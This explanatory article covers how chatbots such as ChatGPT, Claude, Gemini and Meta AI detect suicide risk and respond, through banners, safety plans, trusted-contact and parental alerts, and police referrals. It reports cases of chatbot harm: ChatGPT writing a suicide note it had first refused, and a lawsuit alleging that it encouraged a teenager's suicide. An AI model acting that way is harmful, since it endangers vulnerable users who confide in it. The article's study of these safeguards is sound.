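# Crisis detection and escalation in chatbots: safety, privacy and autonomy

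## How a chatbot notices a person at risk and what it can do next

Crisis detection in a chatbot means using software to find conversations in which a user may be thinking about suicide or self-harm, and then responding as the company has planned. General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are not medical products and are not regulated as such, but people still talk to them about suicide. In response, the companies have added several safeguards: trained replies, helpline banners, blocked answers and, most recently, messages to a parent or friend.

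Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passing wish to a definite plan. Self-harm is deliberate injury to oneself, with or without intent to die. Escalation means passing a case to a person, who may be a company reviewer, a relative, a crisis worker or a police officer.

### Two deaths

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. In MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a story by the US radio network NPR, her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, recounts how a friend later found a ChatGPT log of nearly 1,800 pages on Rottenberg's laptop. Most of it was about ordinary things such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But Rottenberg had also used a prompt shared on Reddit to set ChatGPT up as a therapist named Harry. She told it that she was having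 suicidal thoughts, which her human therapist did not know about. ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included seeing a professional and calling 988, the US suicide and crisis line. It is unclear whether she ever called. ChatGPT at first refused to write a suicide note for her, but later wrote it.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter's distress would have reached the people around her, and that she "might be alive today". The chat log cannot show whether this is true. Both Reiley and Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, saw deep shame in it, and shame might have kept Rottenberg silent even without a chatbot. Whiteside made the narrower criticism that ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. Detection worked in the plainest sense, since Rottenberg stated her thoughts outright and the reply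 addressed them, but nobody else would become involved unless she contacted them herself.

The other case is a lawsuit that a California family filed against OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine. The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. They also claim that OpenAI intentionally weakened its self-harm safeguards before he died, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. The Raines' complaint is about what the chatbot wrote to their son. Reiley, who chose not to sue, also objects to the chatbot's advice, but much of her grief is about things told to the chatbot that no one else got to hear.

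People may confide in a chatbot even when they have a therapist and attentive parents. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), which combined an analysis of Reddit posts with a survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems, found that fear was a more common reason than lack of access to care. Respondents feared burdening the people they loved, being judged, or setting off consequences they could not control. The last fear matters when a company decides how to respond to a person at risk, because some of its possible actions are consequences of that kind.

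### How many people

The best public figures on how often users show signs of suicide risk come from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

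ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week. The same rate gives 1.35 million for the 900 million users that NPR used in August 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* now puts weekly users at more than 1 billion, which would mean at least 1.5 million people. That last figure combines a rate from October 2025 with a user count from 2026, so it holds only if the rate has stayed the same.

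The percentage of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the percentage of messages also includes vaguer and milder signs. One person may also write many such messages, so the percentage of messages cannot be converted into a number of people. The number of people who express any suicidal thoughts in a week should exceed the 1.2 million, but OpenAI did not estimate it.

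The figures also count signs in text that OpenAI's own tools picked out, not people in danger. The company warned that because these signs are so rare, small changes in method can change the result a lot. Its tools wrongly flag some harmless conversations, which pushes the estimate up, and miss some worrying ones, which pushes it down. Adding up the weekly totals would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks. Still, even if the estimate were several times too high, the true number would be hundreds of thousands of people a week.

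### From a message to an action

Suppose that halfway through a conversation about job applications, an adult types that everyone would be better off without her. What happens next varies by company, but the stages are similar.

The chatbot's own reply comes first, and training shapes it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, to answer with empathy and to direct people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom or an international directory of helplines elsewhere. Anthropic shapes Claude's replies through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that Claude receives before each conversation, and through reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards during training for suitable answers. None of these measures involves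 anyone outside the conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that such training can become less reliable over very long exchanges, which is a good reason to have a second system that does not depend on it.

That second system is usually a classifier, a model that reads a message or conversation and scores whether it belongs to some category. Anthropic runs a small one over active conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic's written protocol covers people who may be expressing suicidal thoughts, people who want advice on helping somebody else, and fiction with suicide or self-harm as a major theme. A flag therefore means only that helpline details might be useful, and the user may not be in danger. OpenAI also runs classifiers on the chatbot's own replies and blocks those that go against the model's safety training.

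A sentence like the one in the example is ambiguous by itself, since it could be self-pity after a rejected application or the latest of many such remarks. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to weigh the whole conversation and gave it "safety summaries", short notes about earlier chats that a separate model writes. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. On difficult test cases about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI measured a 50% improvement in safe responses within long conversations and 39% across separate ones. OpenAI designed these tests itself and made them hard, so the gain in everyday use may be quite different. The notes also raise a privacy concern, because they carry forward part of a chat that a user may reasonably think she left behind when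 she opened a new one. They are not always accurate, and averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations.

The system then acts if the score is above a set threshold. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that some content had slipped past its blocks, usually because the classifier had underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting its thresholds. Lowering a threshold raises sensitivity, the share of people at risk who are flagged. It also lowers specificity, the share of other people who are left alone, and so produces more false positives (flags on people who are not at risk). For its helpline banner, Anthropic writes on its help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who could use it. That preference is much easier to defend when a false positive means that a novelist has to dismiss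 a banner with one click than when it means that the novelist's mother gets a message. The right threshold depends on the action it triggers, so a company that takes several kinds of action will probably need several thresholds.

Before a company takes more serious action, its staff or contractors may read the flagged conversation, a step called human review. Claude's banner appears without human review, but OpenAI requires it for Trusted Contact, a feature that lets an adult name someone the company may notify. OpenAI said in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that it aims to review these cases in under an hour. ChatGPT also tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Human review should filter out some false alarms, but it also means that a stranger reads messages that may be very private.

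Sometimes a conversation about risk leads to no action. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying Reuters, reports OpenAI's reply that alerts can take hours to become active after the accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations received notifications. The test included too few accounts to establish a failure rate. But even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a parent who links the accounts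 because of a bad evening might get no alerts that evening.

### The possible actions and what they cost

The table lists the actions roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Action | Who learns of it | What the user can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply | Nobody outside the company | Everything, including whether to go on talking |
| Helpline notice: a banner or message showing how to reach a crisis line | Nobody new; the helpline knows only what the user tells it | Whether to call, and whether to dismiss the notice |
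| Refusing a request or ending the chat | Nobody new | Where else to turn, but the user loses the answer or the conversation |
| Alert to a chosen person or a parent | The recipient and any company reviewer | For adults, whether to name a contact beforehand; very little once a reviewer approves the alert |
| Call to emergency services | Dispatchers, responders and perhaps the household | Almost nothing until the responders leave |

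The order is only rough because privacy and choice do not always go together. Refusing a request reveals nothing to anyone, but it overrides what the user asked for, which makes it a clear case of paternalism (interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good). Alerting a friend whom the user named months earlier discloses something intimate, but the user gave permission in advance.

Of the actions that go beyond the reply itself, helpline notices intrude least on privacy and autonomy. A Claude user can dismiss the banner for about two hours, and neither using it nor ignoring it affects the account. Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to the helplines. But a notice may also achieve little. Holly Wilcox, who directs the suicide prevention center at the Johns Hopkins school of public health, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a trained human,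 and that the chatbots do not provide one. The plan ChatGPT gave Rottenberg included the right number, among what her mother remembers as a lot of bullet points.

A chatbot can refuse a request without ending the conversation. If a user asks for self-harm instructions, ChatGPT should decline to give them, show local crisis resources and continue the conversation. Ending the chat would leave the person without a listener, possibly when they most need one.

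Companies try to limit the loss of privacy from alerts by restricting what the alerts disclose. OpenAI's notification to a Trusted Contact gives the general reason, that self-harm came up in a worrying way, but leaves out the transcript. The contact still learns that the user discussed self-harm, which is what some users went to a chatbot to avoid telling anyone. Teenagers have less say, since the alert goes to the parent whose account is linked to theirs. By default, parents cannot read their child's chats, and OpenAI has promised to share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the child.

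The furthest step is contacting emergency services. This can lead to a wellness check, in which police or other responders visit a person to see whether they are safe, and it would require the company to disclose who and where the user is. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy, although it might refer imminent threats to other people. But for minors, its later parental controls included a warning system that The Decoder reported alerts parents "or, if necessary, emergency services".

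The table omits one drawback because it affects every user. To find the 0.15%, a classifier must also check the messages of the other 99.85% for signs of suicide, including those of people who never see a banner or trigger an alert. How much this matters if no human reads the messages is one of the main points in dispute.

These trade-offs lead to four views of what a company should do. The first is that the system should alert someone who can step in, because a person in acute danger may be unable or unwilling to ask for help. The second is that it should show users where to find help and leave the decision to them. The third is that companies should decide whether a chatbot that detects danger should stop or keep talking. The fourth is that companies should monitor less, because monitoring intrudes on everyone and may teach the people most at risk to keep quiet.

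## The case for alerting someone who can step in

The simplest case for alerts comes from Laura Reiley, who believes her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, might still be alive if the people around her had known how distressed she was. In the fall of 2024, Reiley and her husband could see that Rottenberg was anxious and sleeping badly. Reiley told NPR that they assumed this was because she was looking for work. OpenAI had a record of what Rottenberg was thinking, but nobody there was in a position to sit with her. Her parents could have stepped in, but they did not know enough.

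Part of the argument is that a company fails a person if its software detects that they are in danger and the company tells nobody. OpenAI accepts a mild version of this argument for teenagers. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), it expected some false alarms but thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

OpenAI justified Trusted Contact, its alert feature for adults, by citing expert guidance that social connection is among the most important protections against suicide. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, makes the same point in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

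This second part doesn't show that alerts work. People with close ties may well be at lower risk, but a message from a software company to one of their friends won't necessarily lower it further. Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, endorsed the feature in the launch announcement on the narrower grounds that choosing a trusted person in advance can make it easier to reach out when it matters. That is a reason to have people name a contact, but whether the company should then write to the contact depends on what happens after such alerts.

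Supporters of alerts also differ over consent. OpenAI alerts an adult's friend only if the adult has signed up for it. Reiley's argument suggests that opt-in alerts may not be enough, because Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts even from her therapist and might never have named anyone to contact. To be sure of reaching her family, an alert would have had to go out without her consent, which is much harder to defend for a 29-year-old than for a 13-year-old.

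### The comparison with a therapist

Supporters often point to what a human professional would have to do. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* notes that ChatGPT did not report that Rottenberg was a danger to herself, "which a human therapist would be mandated to do".

The best-known legal source for this idea, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), concerns danger to someone other than the patient. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar at the psychologist's request and then let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to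 another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or calling the police, even though the patient spoke in confidence. Many other states later adopted some version of the duty.

In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a young woman who had died by suicide sued her psychiatrist, partly because he had not warned them. A California appeals court refused to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to their case because it covers violence against others, not harm to oneself. Therapists do owe suicidal patients reasonable care, and their professional ethics allow them to break confidentiality to protect a patient. But they are not generally required to tell the family, which is one option among several, along with a safety plan, more frequent sessions or admission to a hospital.

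The comparison is weaker still for a chatbot. A therapist takes on duties by accepting a particular person as a patient, whereas OpenAI offers a general-purpose product to a billion people. California's Supreme Court thought this kind of difference mattered in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), when it declined to require pastors and other counselors who are not therapists to refer a suicidal person to professional help. Rottenberg's chatbot may have been legally closer to the pastors than to a therapist, even though she called it one.

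A therapist can also assess the patient by asking whether there is a plan, noticing when an answer comes too quickly, and comparing how the patient seems today with last month. A classifier only scores text, and even a human reviewer at OpenAI reads the conversation without talking to the user. Lastly, a therapist knows who the patient is and usually has an address and an emergency contact, while a chatbot company may have little more than an email address.

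The comparison still partly holds. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), argued that conversations with AI deserve the kind of legal protection given to talks with a doctor or lawyer. He accepted exceptions, and listed threats to someone's life among the risks that might go to human review. It would be odd to claim a doctor's confidentiality for these conversations and reject every duty that limits it. Users who sign up for alerts also fill some of the gaps in the comparison, because they ask the company to act and tell it whom to contact, although the missing assessment is harder to replace.

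### Trusted Contact, step by step

A woman who wants her brother to hear if she is ever in serious trouble can enter his email address and, optionally, his phone number in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, recommends giving both and talking to him first. They must both be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. She can name only one person, and the feature works only on personal accounts, not on those provided by an employer or university.

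Her brother then receives an invitation that explains the role, and has one week to accept. The system has nobody to alert until he does. He doesn't need a ChatGPT account. If he declines or doesn't respond in time, OpenAI tells her so that she can choose someone else. Either of them can end the arrangement later.

Some months later she writes to ChatGPT about wanting to die. If the automated monitoring finds signs of a serious safety concern, ChatGPT shows her a message that it may notify her brother and suggests ways for her to contact him herself. OpenAI promises not to send any conversation to a reviewer or notify her brother unless she has seen this message. She therefore learns that an alert is possible before a stranger reads her words, and has a chance to call her brother and explain in her own way. Like any such warning, the message may also lead her to stop typing.

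A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether the conversation may indicate a serious safety situation. OpenAI aims to review it within an hour but does not guarantee this. If the reviewers think the concern is real, her brother gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app, but he does not see any of the chat. In its published sample message, OpenAI names the user, tells him that she discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, and asks him to reach out. It also warns him that the system may have misread the conversation.

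When OpenAI launched the feature in May 2026, it described alerts about self-harm, but the help page now refers only to suicide. The feature may therefore not cover someone who injures herself without wanting to die.

Her brother then has to decide what to do. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises him to find a private moment, listen, and ask directly whether she is thinking of ending her life, since research shows that the question does not increase suicidal thoughts. If he cannot reach her, it advises trying another way or asking someone else she trusts to check on her, and if he thinks she is in immediate danger, calling emergency services. It also tells him that he is not responsible for keeping her safe, though he may not feel that way just after reading the alert.

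This arrangement gives the hardest decision to someone who has seen less of the conversation than the reviewer. He has to judge how serious things are from a message of a few lines, and a frightened relative may well call the police when the reviewer would not have. But he knows his sister, probably knows where she is, and can hear her voice on the phone, which is probably more useful than the transcript for judging whether she is safe tonight. None of this helps if he is asleep or on a plane, so OpenAI is right to state that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

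### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in September 2025, before it introduced alerts for adult users' contacts. It consulted child-safety groups and the attorneys general of California and Delaware on the wider set of parental controls. Either the parent or the teenager can ask to link their accounts, and the other has to accept. If the system then detects possible self-harm and trained reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

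The adult feature requires the user's agreement at every stage before the crisis. A teenager agrees only to the link and does not choose which adult will get the message. Altman explained that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens.

In practice the alerts have been unreliable. In the assessment where more than a dozen newly linked test accounts produced no alerts, accounts that testers used for weeks did produce some. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports four alerts in all. Before OpenAI launched its teen mode in August 2026, testers sent 990 prompts from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these prompts called for crisis resources, but the linked parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. A second account, tested with 450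 prompts after the launch, also produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the relevant topics.

Four alerts are too few to show what triggers them. Common Sense Media concluded that a long history of worrying conversations matters more than the severity of a single one. That is plausible, but some of the new accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours that OpenAI says alerts need. The delays are a clearer problem, because an alert that arrives after three days is of little use in an acute crisis. None of the alerts gave the time of the conversation behind it, so a parent could not tell whether it had happened that evening or the previous weekend. Some mental health apps designed for teenagers did much better in the organization's tests. A parent or guardian received a phone call within 15 minutes of the first explicit disclosure.

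Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced alerts for searches before alerts for chatbot conversations. In February 2026 Instagram announced that it would alert parents whose children search for suicide or self-harm (Ortutay, *As Meta battles addiction claims in court*, 2026). In July Meta extended the approach to its chatbot, Meta AI (Meta, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*, 2026). These alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, with other countries to follow by the end of the year. Bell's *Meta Will Now Alert Parents If Teens 'Repeatedly' Search For Self-Harm Content* (2026) reports that Meta brought the search alerts to Facebook in October.

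Meta built a separate AI system to find conversations in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly, and staff review every flagged chat before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is still ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent anyway. It admits that some parents will get a distressing message needlessly, and calls this "the right starting point". The policy makes sense if a false alarm leads only to one awkward conversation, but much less sense in a home where a child would be punished for talking about suicide.

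Larry Magid, who runs the online safety group ConnectSafely and argued for Meta's approach, believes that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if a child may be at risk. Few people would dispute either point, but people disagree about how much risk justifies an alert, and Meta has set a low threshold.

### When a company calls the police

OpenAI treats threats to other people differently from risks of self-harm. If its systems detect someone planning to hurt others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not stated a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass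 attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police. That rule probably still holds for adults. In its April 2026 statement, the company listed crisis resources, advice to seek emergency help, alerts to parents and the upcoming trusted contact feature as its responses to self-harm, and mentioned police referrals only for harm to others. OpenAI gave the 200 referrals alongside plans for a report on preventing violence, so there is no reason to read them as a change of policy on suicide. But OpenAI has not repeated the 2025 rule in these later statements, and the word "currently" left it free to change the rule.

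The position on minors has been different since September 2025, when Altman wrote that if a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents and, if it can't reach them, will contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. When OpenAI released parental controls less than two weeks later, it was still "working on the right process" for reaching emergency services. The April 2026 statement describes alerts to parents but does not mention contacting the police about a suicidal teenager, so parents probably can't rely on OpenAI to do so.

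OpenAI says it keeps the police out of self-harm cases because conversations with ChatGPT are private. But violent fantasies are private too, so privacy alone cannot explain why threats to others are treated differently. A better explanation is the reasoning behind *Tarasoff*, that the possible victim of an attack does not know about the danger and has not accepted it, while a suicidal person already knows. Supporters of alerts can answer that knowing about a danger does little to protect someone who, in an acute crisis, no longer wants to avoid it.

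Meta alerts emergency services when it becomes aware of a Facebook or Instagram post that suggests a credible risk of suicide, and it made over 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025. In July 2026, Meta said it was building the same ability for adults' and teenagers' conversations with Meta AI. Unlike Trusted Contact, this would not require an adult to have named anyone or agreed to anything.

Unlike a chat, a post is something its author chose to show other people. Chatbots could also produce far more referrals. If OpenAI referred just one in a thousand of the roughly 1.2 million people a week in its 2025 estimate, it would make about 1,200 referrals a week, or 62,000 a year, more than three times Meta's worldwide total. Whether those referrals would save lives depends on how many of the people were in danger and what happens when responders arrive.

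### People the alerts may not reach

An optional feature protects only people who know about it. Rhitu Chatterjee of NPR looked into Trusted Contact in September 2026, four months after its launch. She, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a notice about it in ChatGPT. When her colleague Megan Lim then signed up as a new user, ChatGPT did not mention the feature. Lim asked about it by voice, and ChatGPT first suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice and that there had been "good adoption", but gave no numbers.

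This is a fault in how OpenAI presents the feature, and the company could fix it fairly easily. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that ideally everyone would be offered the feature before any emergency. NPR compared this to the emergency contact people list at a doctor's office, which is a good model because people can fill in the form without thinking of themselves as suicidal.

The need to plan ahead is harder to solve. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts, but the contact still has to accept, which may not happen in time to help that night. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried the setup and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset. Her organization runs peer support groups for people who have had suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. In focus groups, members said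 they would like to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they described someone they could reach out to themselves, which is not quite the same as someone a company contacts.

Those members have already told somebody. Lockman expects more reluctance from people who never have, since people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Naming a contact may seem to them like one more imposition. A therapist can work through that belief with a patient and help choose the right person, but Lockman doubts a chatbot can do the same. If she is right, mostly people who are already fairly willing to ask for help will enroll. The feature would still be worth having, but would do little for someone like Rottenberg.

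For teenagers, the alerts work only if a parent has linked the accounts. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that parental controls fail most families because people either do not understand them or do not use them.

Other users have nobody safe to name, or an unsafe person is already listed as their contact. One character testers played in the ChatGPT for Teens assessment was a suicidal 14-year-old living with an abusive father. One of her messages warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Common Sense Media counted the missing alerts as a failure. For a real girl in that situation, alerting her father might have been more dangerous than sending no alert.

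An adult who leaves a violent partner off the emergency contact form may have no one else to name. In August 2025 OpenAI was exploring two ideas that might help. One was to let teenagers, with parental oversight, name a trusted emergency contact, although a controlling parent could presumably block the choice. The other was a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* lends some support to the second idea, finding that apps with licensed professionals offered a safer model than the others it tested. A professional can assess the person and does not live with them. But someone would have to pay for enough professionals, and users would still have to be willing to talk to them.

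## The case for showing where help is and leaving the choice to the user

A helpline notice goes only to the user, who decides whether to seek help. It can't end up with an abusive father, or with a brother who can't respond because he is on a plane. People who favor this approach can accept that some users would be safer if a relative knew. They think adults should generally decide for themselves whether to tell a relative, and that many people will confide in a chatbot only if nothing else happens as a result.

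Laura Reiley, whose daughter's death is central to the case for alerts, recognizes the strength of this argument. She told Stephanie Hepburn in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, an episode of the podcast CrisisTalk, that she thought many people use chatbots this way because a chatbot "does not have the power to rat them out". Showing a notice about where to find help does not give the chatbot that power.

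### Why false positives seem cheap

The other part of the case is that a company can misjudge who is at risk. Suppose a conversation has probability p of coming from someone at risk, and that showing a notice does an average amount of good, B, if the person is at risk and an average amount of harm, C, if they are not. A company that weighs only these two effects should show the notice whenever pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently, whenever p > C/(B + C).

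To take invented numbers, if showing a notice about where to find help does a thousand times as much good when someone is at risk as it does harm when they are not, it is worth showing when the chance that they are at risk is about one in a thousand or higher. This holds even if nearly everyone who sees the notice is safe. If a needed alert to a parent does fifty times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold for an alert is about 2%, roughly twenty times higher.

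The argument also depends on B, which is an average over everyone at risk who sees the notice, including those who ignore it. If the notice helps only one in a hundred of them, B in the first example shrinks a hundredfold and the threshold rises to about 9%. A notice that nobody acts on isn't worth showing at any threshold, however small C is, so the case depends partly on whether people use the helplines.

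### What a Claude user sees

Anthropic's banner is a good example of this approach because the company has published a fair amount about how it works. Suppose a user tells Claude that he doesn't see the point of going on. Anthropic's classifier flags the conversation and the banner appears, whether or not Claude itself recognises the risk.

Depending on where the user is, the banner offers a chat with a trained person, a helpline to call or a list of services in their country. Anthropic's examples are Samaritans in the United Kingdom, 988 in the United States and Canada, and Life Link in Japan. A user who dismisses the banner won't see it again for about two hours, but can still open the helpline directory during that time.

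Showing the banner to users who are worried about somebody else is easy to defend, since helplines also advise relatives. Showing it in response to fiction is harder to defend. Some people may describe their own thoughts through a character, but many others are just writing a story, and the classifier can't get clarification from the user.

The helplines come from ThroughLine, a startup that the former youth worker Elliot Taylor runs from his home in rural New Zealand. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) describes a constantly checked network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The checking matters because a wrong number could be worse than none for someone who has finally decided to call. ThroughLine claims in *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries*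 that half of the information on some commonly used helpline sites is out of date. The figure deserves some caution because ThroughLine sells the remedy, but the problem is real. When Hepburn used explicit suicidal language with ChatGPT's voice mode, then running on the older model GPT-4o, it offered no resources until she asked. It then gave her the long number that 988 had replaced, which still connects but is much harder to remember.

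The user may not control everything that happens, for two reasons. First, Anthropic has a separate internal procedure for concerns from outside, such as another person's report that a user may be in danger. Its staff assess how specific and imminent the risk is, but Anthropic doesn't say what they may do next. The promise of a notice and nothing more therefore covers only what the automated system finds. Second, the helplines are generally confidential but may involve emergency services if a responder believes someone is in immediate danger, so the man in Leeds decides whether to call but doesn't fully control what happens after that.

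The banner also has a small privacy gap. In its terms for one partner's version of its directory, ThroughLine reserves the right to collect usage data, so opening a list of suicide helplines may leave a record with a company the user has never heard of. This is much less intrusive than passing on a conversation, which Anthropic does not do.

### The five-minute safety plan

The banner may also lead to a safety plan, which a person writes for times when suicidal thoughts return or get worse. *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons*, a review of safety planning, lists the usual six parts: the person's own warning signs, ways of coping alone, people who can distract them, family or friends who can help in a crisis, mental health services to contact, and steps to keep the means of suicide out of reach.

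Claude's version of the plan comes from Koko, a nonprofit that has also offered self-guided exercises through Tumblr. It takes about five minutes, is free and anonymous, and is available in nine languages. Koko sees nothing from Claude. The plan improves on a banner with only a number because it gives people who would never phone a stranger something else to do. But Anthropic advises people to make the plan when they feel "a little steadier", and the banner is most likely to appear when they don't.

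The evidence for safety plans that a patient and a health professional make together is fairly encouraging. *Context, Timing and Individualized Care*, a 2025 evaluation, cites reductions in suicidal behavior of up to 45%. But a 2026 review, *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, found that plans seem to work better alongside follow-up calls and other care than by themselves. When someone makes a plan alone and anonymously, there is nobody to make those calls.

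The results for young people are worse. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies of safety planning as a standalone treatment and found no association with reductions in suicidal thoughts, suicidal behavior, suicide attempts or return visits to hospital. The studies had a moderate to high risk of bias, so this doesn't prove that the plans are useless. Claude is for adults only, so the finding is less troubling for Anthropic than for a company that allows teenagers to use its chatbot.

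Plans that people complete on a screen have had much less testing. In *Computer Administered Safety Planning for Individuals at Risk for Suicide* (2017), Boudreaux, Brown and colleagues built a self-administered version but tested only whether people could use it. They noted that an ordinary plan often takes 20 minutes or more, which is at least four times as long as Koko's. *Translating Suicide Safety Planning Components Into the Design of mHealth App Features*, a 2024 review, found that only four of 14 small pilot studies measured anything related to suicide, and the largest of those four had 22 participants. *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits* (2025) lists a few earlier studies in which suicidal thoughts fell, but none followed people for more than three months.

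*Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults*, a pilot randomized trial from 2026, compared young adults who had only a safety plan with others who also had an app called STARS. Among 26 app users, those who opened their plan more often had larger drops in suicidal thoughts over two months (a correlation of −0.47). Opening the plan may have helped, or people who were already recovering may have had more energy to open it. After six months, two of the 29 people with only a plan reported suicidal behavior and none of the 28 app users did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had a plan, so the trial couldn't show whether having one is better than having none.

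None of these studies tested Koko's plan, and the 45% figure comes from a much more involved kind of help. The plan is probably still worth offering, since it takes so little effort from anyone.

### How other companies' notices differ

The help notice in Google's chatbot, Gemini, is harder to dismiss than Claude's. In April 2026, Google redesigned the "Help is available" panel for conversations in which someone may need mental health information, according to *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026). For a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, it added a "one-touch" version that lets the user call, text or chat with a helpline or open its website. Once that version appears, the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. This suits someone who isn't ready at first but changes their mind an hour later, though it is less suitable for a novelist writing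 about suicide.

ChatGPT shows a small message such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in", with helplines from ThroughLine. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the message can appear in response to what the user types or to pages they view in ChatGPT Atlas, the company's web browser. Someone reading a news report about a suicide might therefore get one. The interruption is fairly harmless, but it means the monitoring covers what people read as well as what they write.

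Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, started with a simple pop-up. According to the company's announcement, quoted by Futurism, it appeared when a user typed "certain phrases related to self-harm or suicide" and pointed to the national lifeline. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) quoted a similar promise, limited to "certain cases". A system that relies on set phrases will tend to miss people who only hint at suicide and to flag people who are quoting a song. The company has since worked with ThroughLine and Koko, but when Hepburn tried it, she needed several clicks to reach the resources. She found that Claude and Gemini consistently offered help, whether or not her language was explicit.

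Some companies combine the notice with stronger measures. CHAI, another app for chatting with AI characters, scans every message for self-harm content. According to CHAI's *Safety Center*, the system then refuses to reply or substitutes a safer answer, and refers users who express an intent to harm themselves to crisis services. The company is then doing more than giving information, and the argument that false positives do little harm no longer applies, because a user flagged by mistake loses the conversation.

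### What a notice can cost

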